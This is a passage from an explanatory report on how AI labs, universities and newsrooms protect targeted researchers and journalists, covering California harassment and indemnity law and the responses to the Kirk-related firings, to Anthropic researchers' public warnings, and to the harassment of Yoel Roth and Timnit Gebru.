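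If the threshold for reporting chats to the police were published, users would know what could get them reported. A researcher named in a threatening chat would know whether to expect a police report, and she could ask whether anyone would tell her about it. The public record does not show whether Anthropic tells employees when a user threatens them in a conversation they will never see.

### What universities and newsrooms can afford

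Few universities or newspapers could match this. A newsroom the size of Protocol, which had 50 journalists, would have struggled to pay even one analyst on Anthropic's salary scale. Large broadcasters often have security advisers, mainly for reporters in war zones. A smaller newsroom is more likely to rely on the local police, a guard at the door and an editor who reads the threats. It might hire a specialist firm for a single bad case.

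Many American universities are better placed because they have their own police. Many also have threat assessment teams, which spread after a student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. Virginia now requires its public universities to have one. These teams mostly deal with people known to somebody on campus, such as students and employees. Unlike a lab analyst studying an anonymous account, they can talk to a tutor or counsellor who has met the person. They have less information when the hostility comes from strangers in another state.

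Campus police can walk a researcher to her car, remove a stranger from a lecture or move her office to a locked floor. If she lives in another town, they usually have to ask the police there to watch her house. She then has much the same gap in protection at home as a researcher at an AI lab, but the lab could easily pay to fill it.

Universities and newsrooms also have less freedom to watch their critics. The First Amendment, which protects speech from state interference, binds public universities in the United States but not private companies. A state university that kept files on peaceful protesters could face a lawsuit, and public-records laws might force it to release some of the files. Its own students and staff may be among the protesters. Newspapers are private and face no such limit, but they need the trust of the people they write about. A reporter would struggle to get an interview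 with activists who knew that the paper's security desk was tracking them.

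## Legal help and the employer's legal duties

A targeted researcher may want a lawyer to stop an attacker, to answer a lawsuit or subpoena, or to make her employer protect her. The employer's lawyers can help against outsiders, but they work for the employer and can't advise her on whether it has done enough. Each need involves different laws, and if Nora Feld works in San Francisco, most of those that matter to her are California laws.

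### Stopping an attacker

Section 527.8 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets an employer seek a restraining order for an employee who has suffered harassment, violence or a credible threat of violence. Harassment became a ground only in January 2025, according to the National Law Review. The order can bar the restrained person from contacting the employee or coming within a set distance of them, and the court can extend it to the employee's family and colleagues. The restrained person may not own or buy a gun while the order lasts.

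Under the statute reproduced in WomensLaw's *527.8. Harassment, unlawful violence, or credible threat of violence at workplace*, a judge normally decides on a temporary order the same day or the next court day. The order lasts up to 21 days, or 25 if the court extends the time for a hearing. If the judge then finds clear and convincing evidence, a full order can last three years, and the employer can renew it without showing any new incident. The employer must first let Feld choose not to be named in the temporary order. If she makes that choice, the employer can still request an order to protect her colleagues.

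But a court must be able to reasonably interpret the harassment or threat as carried out, or to be carried out, at the workplace. WomensLaw's *Workplace violence restraining orders* explains that the harassment or threat can arrive online. The Oklahoma customer who told Anthropic he would come to its office with a pistol made this kind of threat, but the account that published Feld's home address and suggested visiting her probably doesn't meet the requirement.

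The law also works better against a single persistent attacker than against a crowd. It defines harassment as a course of conduct, meaning a series of acts with a continuing purpose. If 400 strangers each send Feld one insult, perhaps none of them has harassed her in this sense. The employer must also have the court papers served on the attacker, which is hard when the account is anonymous. The order cannot forbid constitutionally protected speech. Some details may soon change, because on 30 September 2026 the governor signed two bills that amend the section, according to Littler's *California Expands and Modernizes Workplace Violence Restraining Order Protections*.

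For a threat to her home, Feld can seek a civil harassment order herself, which has no workplace requirement and can last five years. Her lab cannot apply in its own name, but it can pay her lawyer. She would have to describe what frightened her in a court file under her own name, which some targets will not want to do during the attack.

Since January 2025, California has also let victims of doxxing sue for damages. Feld would have to show that the poster published her details without consent, intending to make her fear for her safety and to bring about imminent unwanted contact, injury or harassment by others. A court can award $1,500 to $30,000 even if she can't prove a financial loss, plus legal fees. A post that gives her address and suggests a visit makes a much better case than one with only the address. If the poster is anonymous, she would first have to sue an unnamed defendant and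 subpoena the platform for the account's details. Federal law usually shields the platform itself from liability.

Suing for defamation is slower and riskier. The climate scientist Michael Mann sued two writers and their publishers in 2012 over posts that accused him of manipulating data and compared him to a convicted child abuser. In 2024 a jury awarded him just over $1 million, almost all of it punitive damages against one writer. The next year the judge cut the punitive damages to $5,000, and the court ordered Mann to pay about $530,000 towards the legal costs of National Review, a publisher that had won its part of the case.

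Suing in California carries a further risk because of the state's law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are suits meant to silence people. A defendant can ask for early dismissal of a claim over speech on a public issue, and a plaintiff who loses that motion normally pays the defendant's legal fees. The law would protect Feld if a critic sued her over her podcast, but the critic could also use it if Feld sued. A lab should also hesitate to fund such a case, because readers may see a very rich company trying to silence a critic, which could attract more attackers.

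### When attackers use the law

Inside Higher Ed reports that the campaigns Rebekah Tromble and Kathleen Searles studied had also moved offline, into lawsuits, lawmakers' demands for information and "weaponized" freedom of information requests. Researchers cannot block or ignore these as they might an abusive email.

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied the abuse of online platforms, including the spread of false claims. In 2020, it helped lead the Election Integrity Partnership with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, which Kate Starbird co-founded. The partnership tracked false rumours about voting and reported some posts to the platforms. Critics accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. The House Judiciary Committee demanded documents and interviews, and subpoenaed Stanford in 2023. That same year, two conservative activists sued Stanford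 and some of its researchers.

Stanford paid for the legal defence when its Internet Observatory faced two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries. In June 2024 the Washington Post, citing an unnamed person, reported that these had cost the university millions of dollars. By then the observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, had left, and Stanford had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. The observatory's election work ended, but its research on child safety continued. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure, and said that the founding grants were running out.

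Both explanations could be partly right. Donors may avoid a project that attracts subpoenas, and a university that has spent millions defending a small team has less reason to rescue it. Later that month, after the observatory had lost most of its staff, the Supreme Court rejected a related case against the federal government because the plaintiffs had not shown they had standing to sue.

Starbird's centre survived and studied rumours about the 2024 election under its own name. She had given the House committee an interview in 2023, and critics had filed many requests for the centre's records. The University of Washington is a public body, so its employees' work emails are generally open to such requests. State law does not let the university refuse a request because the requester is hostile, and a court can fine it up to $100 a day for wrongly withholding a record.

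Washington state law allows public money to pay for the defence of an employee who is sued over good-faith acts in the course of official duties. There seems to be no published total for what the attacks on Starbird's centre cost the university. Much of the burden was probably staff time, since researchers have to help find the emails and check them for private details about students or interviewees.

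These cases suggest that an employer that wants the research to continue must do more than pay the team's lawyers. It may also have to replace funding from donors who withdraw and provide staff to handle document requests.

The University of Virginia went further for a former employee. In 2010, five years after Mann had moved to another university, the state's attorney general demanded documents about his research. The University of Virginia spent more than half a million dollars resisting the demand and won in Virginia's Supreme Court in 2012. It had its own reason to fight, since the demand threatened the independence of all its researchers. A lab might have a similar reason to defend a former employee's work, but a weaker one if she had since become its critic.

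### Legal defence funds and newsroom lawyers

Mann's troubles also led supporters to set up the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund in 2011. It gives climate scientists free legal advice and helps them find or pay for lawyers. This help matters even when a university has good lawyers, because the university may prefer to hand over a batch of emails and end the dispute, while the scientist wants to keep correspondence with colleagues private.

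Newsrooms have long dealt with libel suits, which usually name both the reporter and the publisher. One legal team often defends both, and the publisher or its insurer pays. PEN America's guide recommends including legal staff on the task force that handles online abuse, alongside IT and security, because different attacks need different expertise. A newsroom lawyer may also have read the story before publication and know its weak points.

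Freelancers may not have this protection. Some contracts leave them to pay for their own defence, and some require them to cover the publisher's losses if anyone sues over the article. A freelancer who earned $500 for a story could then face a $50,000 legal bill.

Outside organisations provide some of the legal help that employers don't. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press runs a free legal hotline for journalists in the United States, and Media Defence, based in London, helps pay for cases around the world. Reporters Shield, which began in 2023, works more like insurance. Investigative news organisations pay a membership fee, and it helps them with legal threats over their reporting.

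A lab researcher would not normally qualify for any of these, since she is neither a climate scientist nor a journalist. Organisations that support whistleblowers handle disputes with employers, not lawsuits or subpoenas from outsiders. For those, she would depend mostly on her lab's willingness to pay for a lawyer, or on a lawyer working for free.

### What a private lab escapes, and what it still faces

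Stanford is the closer parallel to a frontier lab because both are private. Public-records laws cover government bodies, so nobody can use them to demand Feld's emails from Anthropic or OpenAI. That removes one of the cheapest ways to harass a researcher, since a request may cost almost nothing to send.

The protection doesn't cover messages Feld sends to people at public bodies. If she emails a professor at the University of Washington or an official at a government AI institute, someone can request the message from that body under public records laws. Exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy may protect parts of it. A lab could reduce the risk by telling staff which of their partners are subject to these laws.

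A lab is as exposed to subpoenas as Stanford was. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee asked 16 technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for their communications with the Biden administration about AI and "censorship". These requests were not subpoenas, but the same committee had subpoenaed Stanford. Staff who worked on safeguards or safety policy would probably appear in such records.

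In its stock market filing, Anthropic warns investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Companies list many risks in such filings, so the warning doesn't show that an inquiry is likely. But if there were one, investigators could ask for ordinary researchers' messages as well as executives'.

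Civil lawsuits can also make private messages public. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, court filings disclosed private messages and sworn testimony from people who had worked there. A researcher can be drawn into such a case without being accused of anything, for example because she was copied on a relevant email.

If the lab offers a targeted researcher a lawyer, she should ask whether the lawyer represents her, the lab or both. When she talks to the lab's lawyer, the lab usually decides whether the conversation stays confidential, and it may later disclose it.

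### Who pays if someone sues a lab researcher

California employers must indemnify employees for necessary spending or losses "in direct consequence of the discharge of his or her duties", according to Public.law's *Labor Code section 2802*. The state's courts have applied this to the cost of defending a lawsuit by an outsider over something the employee did as part of the job. If the employer refuses to pay, the employee can sue for the money and the legal fees of recovering it, and no contract can waive the right to indemnity.

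For more than 60 years after 1937, almost all cases under the section were about losses caused by a third party, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, a law firm's guide. Employees now often use the section to claim ordinary work expenses.

Suppose Feld's lab arranged the podcast and she spent four nights in a hotel after the threats. The wording seems broad enough for her to claim the hotel bill, but she would have to persuade a court that the cost was necessary and followed directly from her work. The lab might reply that the cost resulted from a stranger posting her address, not from her work. Promising in advance to cover such costs would be simpler for the lab.

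The law also leaves the employer some control over the defence. In 2013 a California appeal court ruled that a radio-station employee could not make his employer pay for a lawyer he chose himself after the employer's insurer had offered him one. An employee who distrusts the company's lawyer may therefore have to pay for a second opinion.

Directors and senior officers often have a stronger promise of indemnity than other staff. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where section 145 of the state's corporation law lets companies indemnify directors, officers, employees and agents, but requires it only for directors and officers who successfully defend a case. A company can promise more by contract, and separate agreements allow it to give different rights to particular people in any of these groups, according to guidance from the US venture capital association (NVCA, 2020). Some companies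 must indemnify their directors but can decide case by case whether to indemnify officers.

A prospectus commonly states that the company will indemnify its directors and officers and *may* indemnify other employees. That wording would give Feld no enforceable right to indemnification. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic promises indemnification to anyone beyond its directors and officers. Its staff in California can rely on section 2802 either way, but a researcher in another state or country might have only the company's promise.

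Section 2802 does well on the four tests as a protection against lawsuits. It is written down, covers staff at every level and still applies if the employer is annoyed with the employee. Its weakness is that the employee may have to pay the legal costs first and argue for reimbursement afterwards, which could be impossible on a junior salary if the case lasts years.

### The duty to keep staff safe

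The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 553* (2023), which created section 6401.9 of the Labor Code, has required most California employers to keep a written plan for preventing workplace violence since 1 July 2024. The plan must name the people responsible for it, or give their job titles, and explain how employees can report a threat without fear of reprisal. It must also explain how the employer will investigate reports and tell employees the results. Parts of the university and newsroom procedures are similar, but the state can fine an employer that ignores the requirements in this law.

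Employees have a right to see the plan at any time, even if the public does not. They can also ask for the log of violent incidents, which leaves out names, and the employer must provide it free within 15 days. A researcher at a San Francisco lab could learn from the log how many incidents, including threats, the company had recorded and what it did about them. The employer does not have to show her its investigation files, though the regulator can see those.

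The law covers only some online abuse. Its definition of a "threat of violence" explicitly includes social media messages and other online posts, but "workplace violence" includes only violence or threats that occur "in a place of employment". The law also exempts employees who telework from a place of their own choosing. A threat to attack the lab's office should require the company to act under its plan, but a threat against Feld's home probably falls outside the plan, even if she reads it at the office.

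The state regulator, Cal/OSHA, has been writing more detailed rules. Under its March 2026 draft, *Workplace Violence Prevention in General Industry*, employers would not be responsible for messages on personal social media that they did not know about and could not reasonably have known about. If that wording survives, Feld would have good reason to report threats in writing, so that the company could not later say it didn't know about them. The draft would also require employers to offer trauma counselling to employees affected by an incident, and would count stalking connected with the workplace as a hazard.

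California's regulator had released another draft of the rule by August, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Releases Updated Draft Workplace Violence Prevention Rule* (2026). Cal/OSHA says the state's standards board must adopt a final version by 31 December 2026.

Cal/OSHA can fine the company but does not award Feld damages. Another provision, described in Counsel Stack's *California § 2800* (2026), makes employers cover losses caused by their own "want of ordinary care". She might rely on it if the company ignored her report and she had to pay for her own protection. But if she were injured at work, her claim would usually go through workers' compensation, an insurance system that pays without proof of fault and prevents most lawsuits against the employer.

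Harassment law is another possible basis for an employer's duty to act. A Canadian policy brief by Mathews, Tenove and colleagues describes online attacks on researchers as creating a hostile work environment. In California, an employer can be liable when outsiders harass its staff if it knew, or had reason to know, about the harassment and failed to act promptly. Courts also consider how much control the employer had over the outsiders, and it has very little over strangers on X. The harassment must also be connected with a characteristic that the law protects, such as sex or race, so rape threats could qualify but a flood of messages calling Feld a fraud would not.

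Britain has adopted a similar rule. The Employment Rights Act 2025 makes an employer liable if a third party harasses an employee in the course of employment, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The government set October 2026 as the start date. The rule matters to AI labs because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Anthropic and OpenAI have staff there.

The British duty covers sexual harassment and harassment related to characteristics such as race, sex, disability, religion or belief. An anonymous stranger can count as a third party, but abuse sent to a private account at night may not happen "in the course of employment". An employer also can't take every step against someone it can't identify. Tribunals will probably look at what the employer could have done, such as filtering a work inbox or changing the arrangements for a public talk.

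It is less clear whether abuse over AI safety itself could count. In 2009 a British appeal tribunal accepted that belief in man-made climate change can be a protected philosophical belief. A researcher might argue the same for a deeply held belief about the dangers of AI, but this seems untested.

### A threat over a personal post

Now suppose Feld made her argument in a post on her personal account one Sunday evening. Nobody at the lab had asked her to write it. One reader replies that he will come to her office with a gun. Another publishes her home address and suggests that people visit. The table covers the case where she can identify both people.

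| Rule | Threat to come to the office | Home address with a suggestion to visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraining order sought by the lab | Yes, if the threat is credible | Probably not |
| Civil harassment order sought by Feld | Yes, if the threat is credible | Possibly, depending on what else the person has done |
| Workplace-violence plan | Probably, once the lab knows | Probably not |
| Reimbursement under section 2802 | Unlikely | Unlikely |
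| Damages for doxxing | No, because he published no private details | Yes, if she can prove the intent |
| UK duty on third-party harassment, if she worked in London | Only if it is sexual or related to a protected characteristic, and in the course of employment | Same conditions |

The lab can seek a restraining order even though the researcher's post was personal, because the statute applies based on where the threat might be carried out, not why the person made it. A gunman would endanger receptionists and guards whatever had provoked him. Section 2802 covers only losses that came from doing her job, so it usually won't cover losses from an unprompted Sunday post.

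Many cases between the podcast and the Sunday post are unclear. Feld's profile may name her employer, and her manager may have encouraged the team to discuss their research online. If she was explaining a paper the lab had just published, she would have a good argument that posting was part of her job, and an email from her manager asking staff to share the paper would help her prove it. She would have almost no argument if she was commenting on an election.

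Attackers are unlikely to respect this distinction. They may have found Feld because she works at a well-known lab, and they can complain to her employer about a personal post as easily as an official one. A lab could avoid the argument by promising to pay for legal help whenever someone targets an employee because of her work or her connection with the company, whichever account she used. The promise could exclude unrelated disputes, such as a quarrel with a neighbour.

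## Public backing, and who is allowed to answer

Attackers cannot see much of the help described so far. People who phone Nora Feld's lab to demand her dismissal will not know that it has hired a lawyer or filtered her email, but they and her colleagues can read what it says about her in public.

### What a statement of support can do

An employer publishes a statement of support to show attackers that complaints will not get the target fired, and to reassure the target and any colleagues who wonder what would happen if they were next. Stapley says the statement is also for readers who have seen a smear and don't know what to believe, and suggests that it briefly describe the situation and give the newsroom's position on the harassment.

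The journalist should always help draft the statement, since they may know which detail would start a new round of abuse. Stapley advises newsrooms to secure the journalist's accounts and personal data before publishing the statement, because publishing it can increase the harassment. The journalist can then pin the statement to the top of their profiles, and neither the journalist nor the newsroom should engage with the attackers again.

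Newsrooms should tell staff in advance when and how they will issue a statement. An editor who has to decide this during an attack may do more for a star columnist than for a new reporter.

Stapley suggests that organisations answer repeated smears against themselves with a permanent page of questions and answers, especially about funding. Bhekisisa, a South African health newsroom with seven journalists, faced smear campaigns that used its international funding to question its work.

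A statement can easily do harm when the attack is small. If 40 people have insulted Feld, a post from her lab's main account could show the insults to millions. A vague statement may be worse than none, since attackers could take "we are looking into this" as a sign that her job is in doubt.

Employers can also reassure researchers privately. The New Zealand researcher's stress fell after a short email from senior leaders that the attackers probably never saw. Another researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre said the best moral support sometimes comes from a mentor who understands what it is like to be Māori or LGBT+ in a university, rather than from the most senior person. The Centre suggests that personal messages from leaders should ideally come from someone the researcher already knows. An employer can send a private email within an hour, at almost no risk, and decide about a public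 statement the next day.

Neither Stapley's guide nor the Centre's measures whether public statements shorten attacks. The effect would be hard to measure. Employers probably issue statements in the worst cases, so a simple comparison could make statements look harmful even if they help.

### Who may reply

If Feld were a professor, she could probably answer the influencer herself that evening without asking anyone. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has held since 1940 that academics who speak or write as citizens should be free from institutional censorship or discipline, and many universities have adopted this principle. The AAUP also asks them to be accurate, show "appropriate restraint" and make clear that they are not speaking for the institution. The principle doesn't oblige anyone to help a professor defend herself.

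Newspapers usually restrict their reporters more, because readers may take a reporter's opinions as a sign of bias. In 2017, The New York Times told its journalists not to express partisan opinions on social media, though it supported their right to block people who threatened them. Feld, the AI reporter, could correct a factual error about her article, but she might have to leave arguments about AI policy to her editors.

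Such rules can also lead an employer to act against the target during an attack. In January 2020, hours after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died, the Washington Post reporter Felicia Sonmez posted a link to an old article about a rape allegation against him. She received death threats, someone published her address, and she moved to a hotel. The Post suspended her while it considered whether she had broken its social media policy. Hundreds of colleagues signed a letter supporting her, and two days later the paper decided she had not clearly broken the policy and let her return.

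Lab staff work under ordinary corporate rules. Under Google's code of conduct, which also matters for Google DeepMind staff, employees must not reveal confidential information or give the impression that they speak for the company without permission. They should check with their manager and the communications department before speaking publicly on the company's behalf. Under rules like these, Feld could probably post a personal reply, but she couldn't use an unpublished test result, even if it were the best answer to a smear, unless the company decided to release it.

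It is less clear how Anthropic and OpenAI regulate personal posts. Many of their staff speak out. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). But some are nervous about speaking out. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company's legal demands to some of its non-profit critics, and began by saying that he was possibly risking his whole career. Junior employees are likely to be even less sure than he was of how the company would react.

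### The dismissals after Charlie Kirk's death

American universities have some of the strongest written protections for staff speech, but many failed to apply them in September 2025. On 10 September a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, the co-founder of Turning Point USA, the group behind the Professor Watchlist. Activists then searched for people who had criticised or mocked him and urged their employers to fire them.

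A Reuters review that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) published found more than 600 Americans whose employers had fired, suspended, investigated or disciplined them over such comments. That figure covers every kind of employer. The counts for universities are smaller and measure different things:

- At least 26 public colleges and universities fired academics or other staff, by a Chronicle of Higher Education count that WPLN, a Tennessee radio station, cites.
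- The AAUP identified at least 60 cases of retaliation against academics, mostly suspensions and dismissals, according to Oakes, in *Published and Perished*.
- The free-speech group FIRE counted 18 scholars fired over Kirk by the end of 2025, out of 29 fired for any kind of speech that year, as a column in The Blaze reports.

FIRE's number is lower partly because it excludes suspensions and staff who are not scholars. All three counts are probably too low, since some people resign quietly or never learn why their contract ended.

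University of Tennessee emails and text messages obtained by the Knoxville station WUOT show how one decision developed. Tamar Shirinian, an anthropology professor, had commented on a friend's private Facebook post that the world was better off without Kirk, and had also attacked his widow. Two days later a screenshot was circulating widely. Dozens of people who said they were parents, students or alumni wrote to the university. Someone on X tagged a congressman, Tim Burchett, who replied "On it" within two minutes.

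The next morning the university system's president, Randy Boyd, publicly called her comment "reprehensible" and promised "decisive action". Within hours the chancellor, Donde Plowman, had suspended Shirinian and begun proceedings to dismiss her. Shirinian, who calls the comment probably the stupidest she has ever made, told WUOT that she had expected someone to talk to her first.

Boyd's post did the opposite of a statement of support, because it showed everyone who had complained, before any hearing, that complaining worked. The university's board had long had a policy based on the AAUP principle. In 2016, when a law professor at the university tweeted "run them down" about protesters blocking a motorway, the university decided that the First Amendment protected him and took no action.

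An early promise of support did not guarantee continued backing either. Clemson University in South Carolina first said it would uphold the First Amendment, according to FIRE. On 12 September, under pressure from lawmakers, it condemned the posts, and by 16 September it had dismissed three people.

Tennessee argued that Shirinian's comment had made the campus less safe. Universities have to take that possibility seriously, since angry strangers sometimes turn up. But if an employer treats the danger from attackers as a reason to dismiss their target, more threats make the case for dismissal stronger. The evidence was also thin. *Speechless in Knoxville* (Barry, 2026), an opinion article that is scathing about the university, quotes Plowman's sworn testimony that the comment "led to the potential for harm". She accepted that it had neither called for violence nor encouraged it.

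Dismissal doesn't necessarily end an attack. Texas State University fired the historian Thomas Alter on the day Kirk died, over a speech at a socialist conference. He told Oakes that he received death threats afterwards, and he and his wife installed a security system. Mark Bray, a Rutgers historian who wrote a book about antifascism, kept his job but left for Spain with his family after a death threat included their home address. Rutgers let him teach remotely, but Bray thinks universities generally don't treat such threats as a workplace safety issue.

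### What the courts have done

Public employees in the United States have a constitutional right to comment on public affairs in their own time. Barry explains that a government employer can punish such speech if it threatens the employer's ability to function, but must show concrete evidence of that threat. By late May 2026, FIRE knew of 14 federal First Amendment lawsuits by workers who had lost their jobs over comments about Charlie Kirk, according to Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements* (2026).

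In one of the first rulings, within two weeks of Kirk's killing, a federal judge ordered the University of South Dakota to temporarily reinstate Phillip Michael Hook, an art professor, according to Bloomberg Government's *South Dakota Professor's Reinstatement Ordered After Kirk Posts* (2025). The judge thought Hook was likely to win his case. Several other institutions settled before trial, including the University of Tennessee, which paid Shirinian $1.9 million, according to The New York Sun's *Professor Reaches $1.9 Million Settlement After Being Fired Over Post*.

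| Institution | Employee | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Tennessee | Tamar Shirinian, professor | $1.9 million; she did not return |
| Austin Peay State University | Darren Michael, professor | $500,000 and his job back |
| Eastern Florida State College | An accountant | $250,000 |
| Ball State University | Suzanne Swierc, staff member | $225,000 |
| University of South Dakota | Phillip Michael Hook, professor | Temporary order for reinstatement |
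| University of Arkansas | A professor | Lawsuit continuing in November 2026 |
| Emory University (private) | A former employee | Emory asking the court to dismiss the lawsuit |

The four settlements total almost $2.9 million. They are not rulings that the employers broke the law, and the Florida college still defends its decision, according to The College Fix's *Florida college employee fired over Charlie Kirk posts to get $250k* (2026). But institutions confident of winning would have had less reason to pay so much. Fox News also found that many of the academics were back at work by the start of the spring semester.

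A PhD student at Tennessee deactivated his Facebook account the day Shirinian was suspended, and the student newspaper later found that academics were afraid to give interviews. These are individual accounts, but they are what one would expect if colleagues had watched the university's response and concluded that they could be treated the same way. A settlement payment ten months later is unlikely to have reassured all of them.

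The last row of the table may matter most for the labs because Emory, like them, is private. The College Fix's *Fired U. Arkansas professor continues legal battle over online comments* (2026) reports that Emory wants the case thrown out. The First Amendment doesn't bind private employers, so lab staff could not make the constitutional claim that led to those settlements.

### What Anthropic said about its own researchers

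In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his departure in a public letter, warning that "the world is in peril". Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work on AI safety research. It added that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

Both points could well be accurate. Leading a research team is a narrower job than running a company's safeguards, and readers might otherwise have taken the letter as a verdict from Anthropic's top safety official. But the correction also made the warning easier to dismiss. The statement shows how a company can thank someone and protect its own reputation at the same time. CNN paraphrased it, so the original may have been warmer or described Sharma's actual role. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that outsiders were attacking him, so Anthropic was not refusing to defend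 him.

The case of Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks was more delicate because both still worked at Anthropic. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned with a warning about extinction, Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks, who said he was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

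The colleague's original post passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". That is ordinary criticism, and these reports do not mention threats against either of the two men who had joined the argument.

Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's request for comment. Hall wrote in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports a response from Anthropic, which said that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about AI's risks. As quoted there, the company neither backed the two researchers nor distanced itself from them.

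The reason may be an ordinary legal one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and US securities rules limit what a company can say publicly at such a time. Endorsing Hubinger's estimate could have alarmed investors, and rejecting it could have contradicted the prospectus. When Anthropic published the prospectus in October, it acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

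Silence was quite good for the two researchers compared with Tennessee's response. Nobody senior condemned them in public, and there is no mention in these reports of Anthropic disciplining them. The case was also easy for the company to tolerate, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A better test would be how Anthropic responded to an employee who publicly called one of its newly released models unsafe when the company believed it was safe.

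### Backing the person without the opinion

A newspaper that defends a reporter is usually defending an article its own editors approved, whereas a lab may have to defend someone whose remarks could drive away customers. Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, but a junior researcher's reputation is worth far less to shareholders. A company has the most reason to distance itself from an employee when she has said something unpopular, which is also when she most needs its backing.

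The employer can avoid much of this conflict by not taking a position on the opinion itself. Feld's lab could say that she works there, that she was giving her own view, that it will report threats against her to the police, and that the campaign will not affect her job. It could say this even if it thought she was wrong about chatbots. The promise about her job would matter most to her and to the attackers, and it's also the one a company's lawyers are most likely to delete.

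Twitter's defense of Yoel Roth in May 2020 is a good example from outside the frontier labs. Roth ran the company's site integrity team, and President Trump's supporters blamed him after Twitter added a fact-checking label to Trump's posts. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, replied that he was ultimately accountable for the company's actions and wrote, "Please leave our employees out of this." He offered himself as a more suitable target for the criticism, without repeating Roth's name or discussing his views.

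It is unclear whether any frontier lab has done as much for a named safety researcher. Google had an opportunity to back an employee publicly in February 2024, when its Gemini model generated historically inaccurate pictures and critics on X circulated old posts by one of the company's product directors. Google's published apology addressed the product's faults.

Colleagues can sometimes act when a company won't. In March 2026 more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival, in its dispute with the Pentagon (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). People willing to do that for a competitor might also sign a letter for a colleague. Such letters can comfort the target, but they don't bind the employer. More than 1,300 people signed a petition to reinstate Shirinian, but the university fired her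 three months after receiving it.

Even clear public support from an organisation's leader can be short-lived. On 31 October 2022, days after buying Twitter, Elon Musk replied to critics who had found Roth's old political posts. He wrote that he supported Roth and that everyone is entitled to their political beliefs. Roth resigned in November. In December, Musk's own posts set off the pile-on against Roth.

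## When the employer is a party to the dispute, or the job ends

Roth had left Twitter about a month before those posts appeared. The help described so far, from a filtered inbox to a paid lawyer, depends on the employer wanting to give it. His case and three others show what can happen when the employer is in a dispute with the person targeted or no longer employs them.

### Yoel Roth at Twitter

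Roth gives his own account in *Trump Attacked Me. Then Musk Did. It Wasn’t an Accident*, a 2023 New York Times essay reprinted by Portside. In May 2020 his team put a fact-checking label on a post by Donald Trump about postal voting. The next morning Kellyanne Conway, a White House adviser, publicly identified Roth. A day later the New York Post put his old jokes about Republicans on its cover, and Trump called him a "hater". For months strangers demanded that Twitter fire him, or said he should be jailed or killed.

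Jack Dorsey publicly defended Roth, but it is unclear what else Twitter did. Roth's essay doesn't mention the company providing guards, lawyers or help with his personal accounts in 2020. He writes that employees shouldn't have to work out how to protect themselves after an attack has upended their lives, and recommends giving them access to privacy services. His advice may reflect what he lacked at the time, though he doesn't say so.

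By December 2022 Twitter was helping to cause the attack on Roth. On Musk's instructions, it had given selected writers internal documents, many of them sent or received by Roth, which they published as the "Twitter Files". The earliest releases left ordinary employees' names unredacted. Musk then used a paragraph from Roth's doctoral thesis to suggest that Roth condoned paedophilia, a claim Roth calls baseless. Thousands of threatening posts and emails followed.

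Two months later, Roth testified to Congress that the Daily Mail had published where he lived, and that he had to leave his home and sell it (Bove, 2023). He said Twitter had removed "vanishingly little" of the abuse. He has also had armed guards outside his home, but his essay doesn't say who paid for them, and there is no public sign that Twitter did.

Roth also testified that attackers had doxxed much more junior Twitter employees, some as far away as Manila, and threatened their families. If they still worked there, their jobs gave them little protection from an attack that the company's own documents had set off.

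Dorsey's support in 2020 was a personal decision that did not bind the next owner. A contract usually would have, because a company's contracts generally stay in force when someone buys it. Written protection therefore matters even to staff who trust their current chief executive.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes the dispute. Her manager had approved the paper, but executives later told her to retract it or remove the names of Google staff. She asked who had objected and said she would leave after a handover if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

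On 4 December 2020, two days after she left, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, published an account saying that she had resigned and that the paper had not met the standard for publication. About 7,000 people, including some 2,700 Google employees, signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the circumstances of her departure, but Google did not take her back.

A harassment campaign began at about the same time. The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* describes two prominent critics, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos and the former whistleblower Michael Lissack, and anonymous accounts, many created around the time Gebru left. She also described racist messages telling her to "go back to Africa", and suspected that many of the accounts were fakes set up to harass her.

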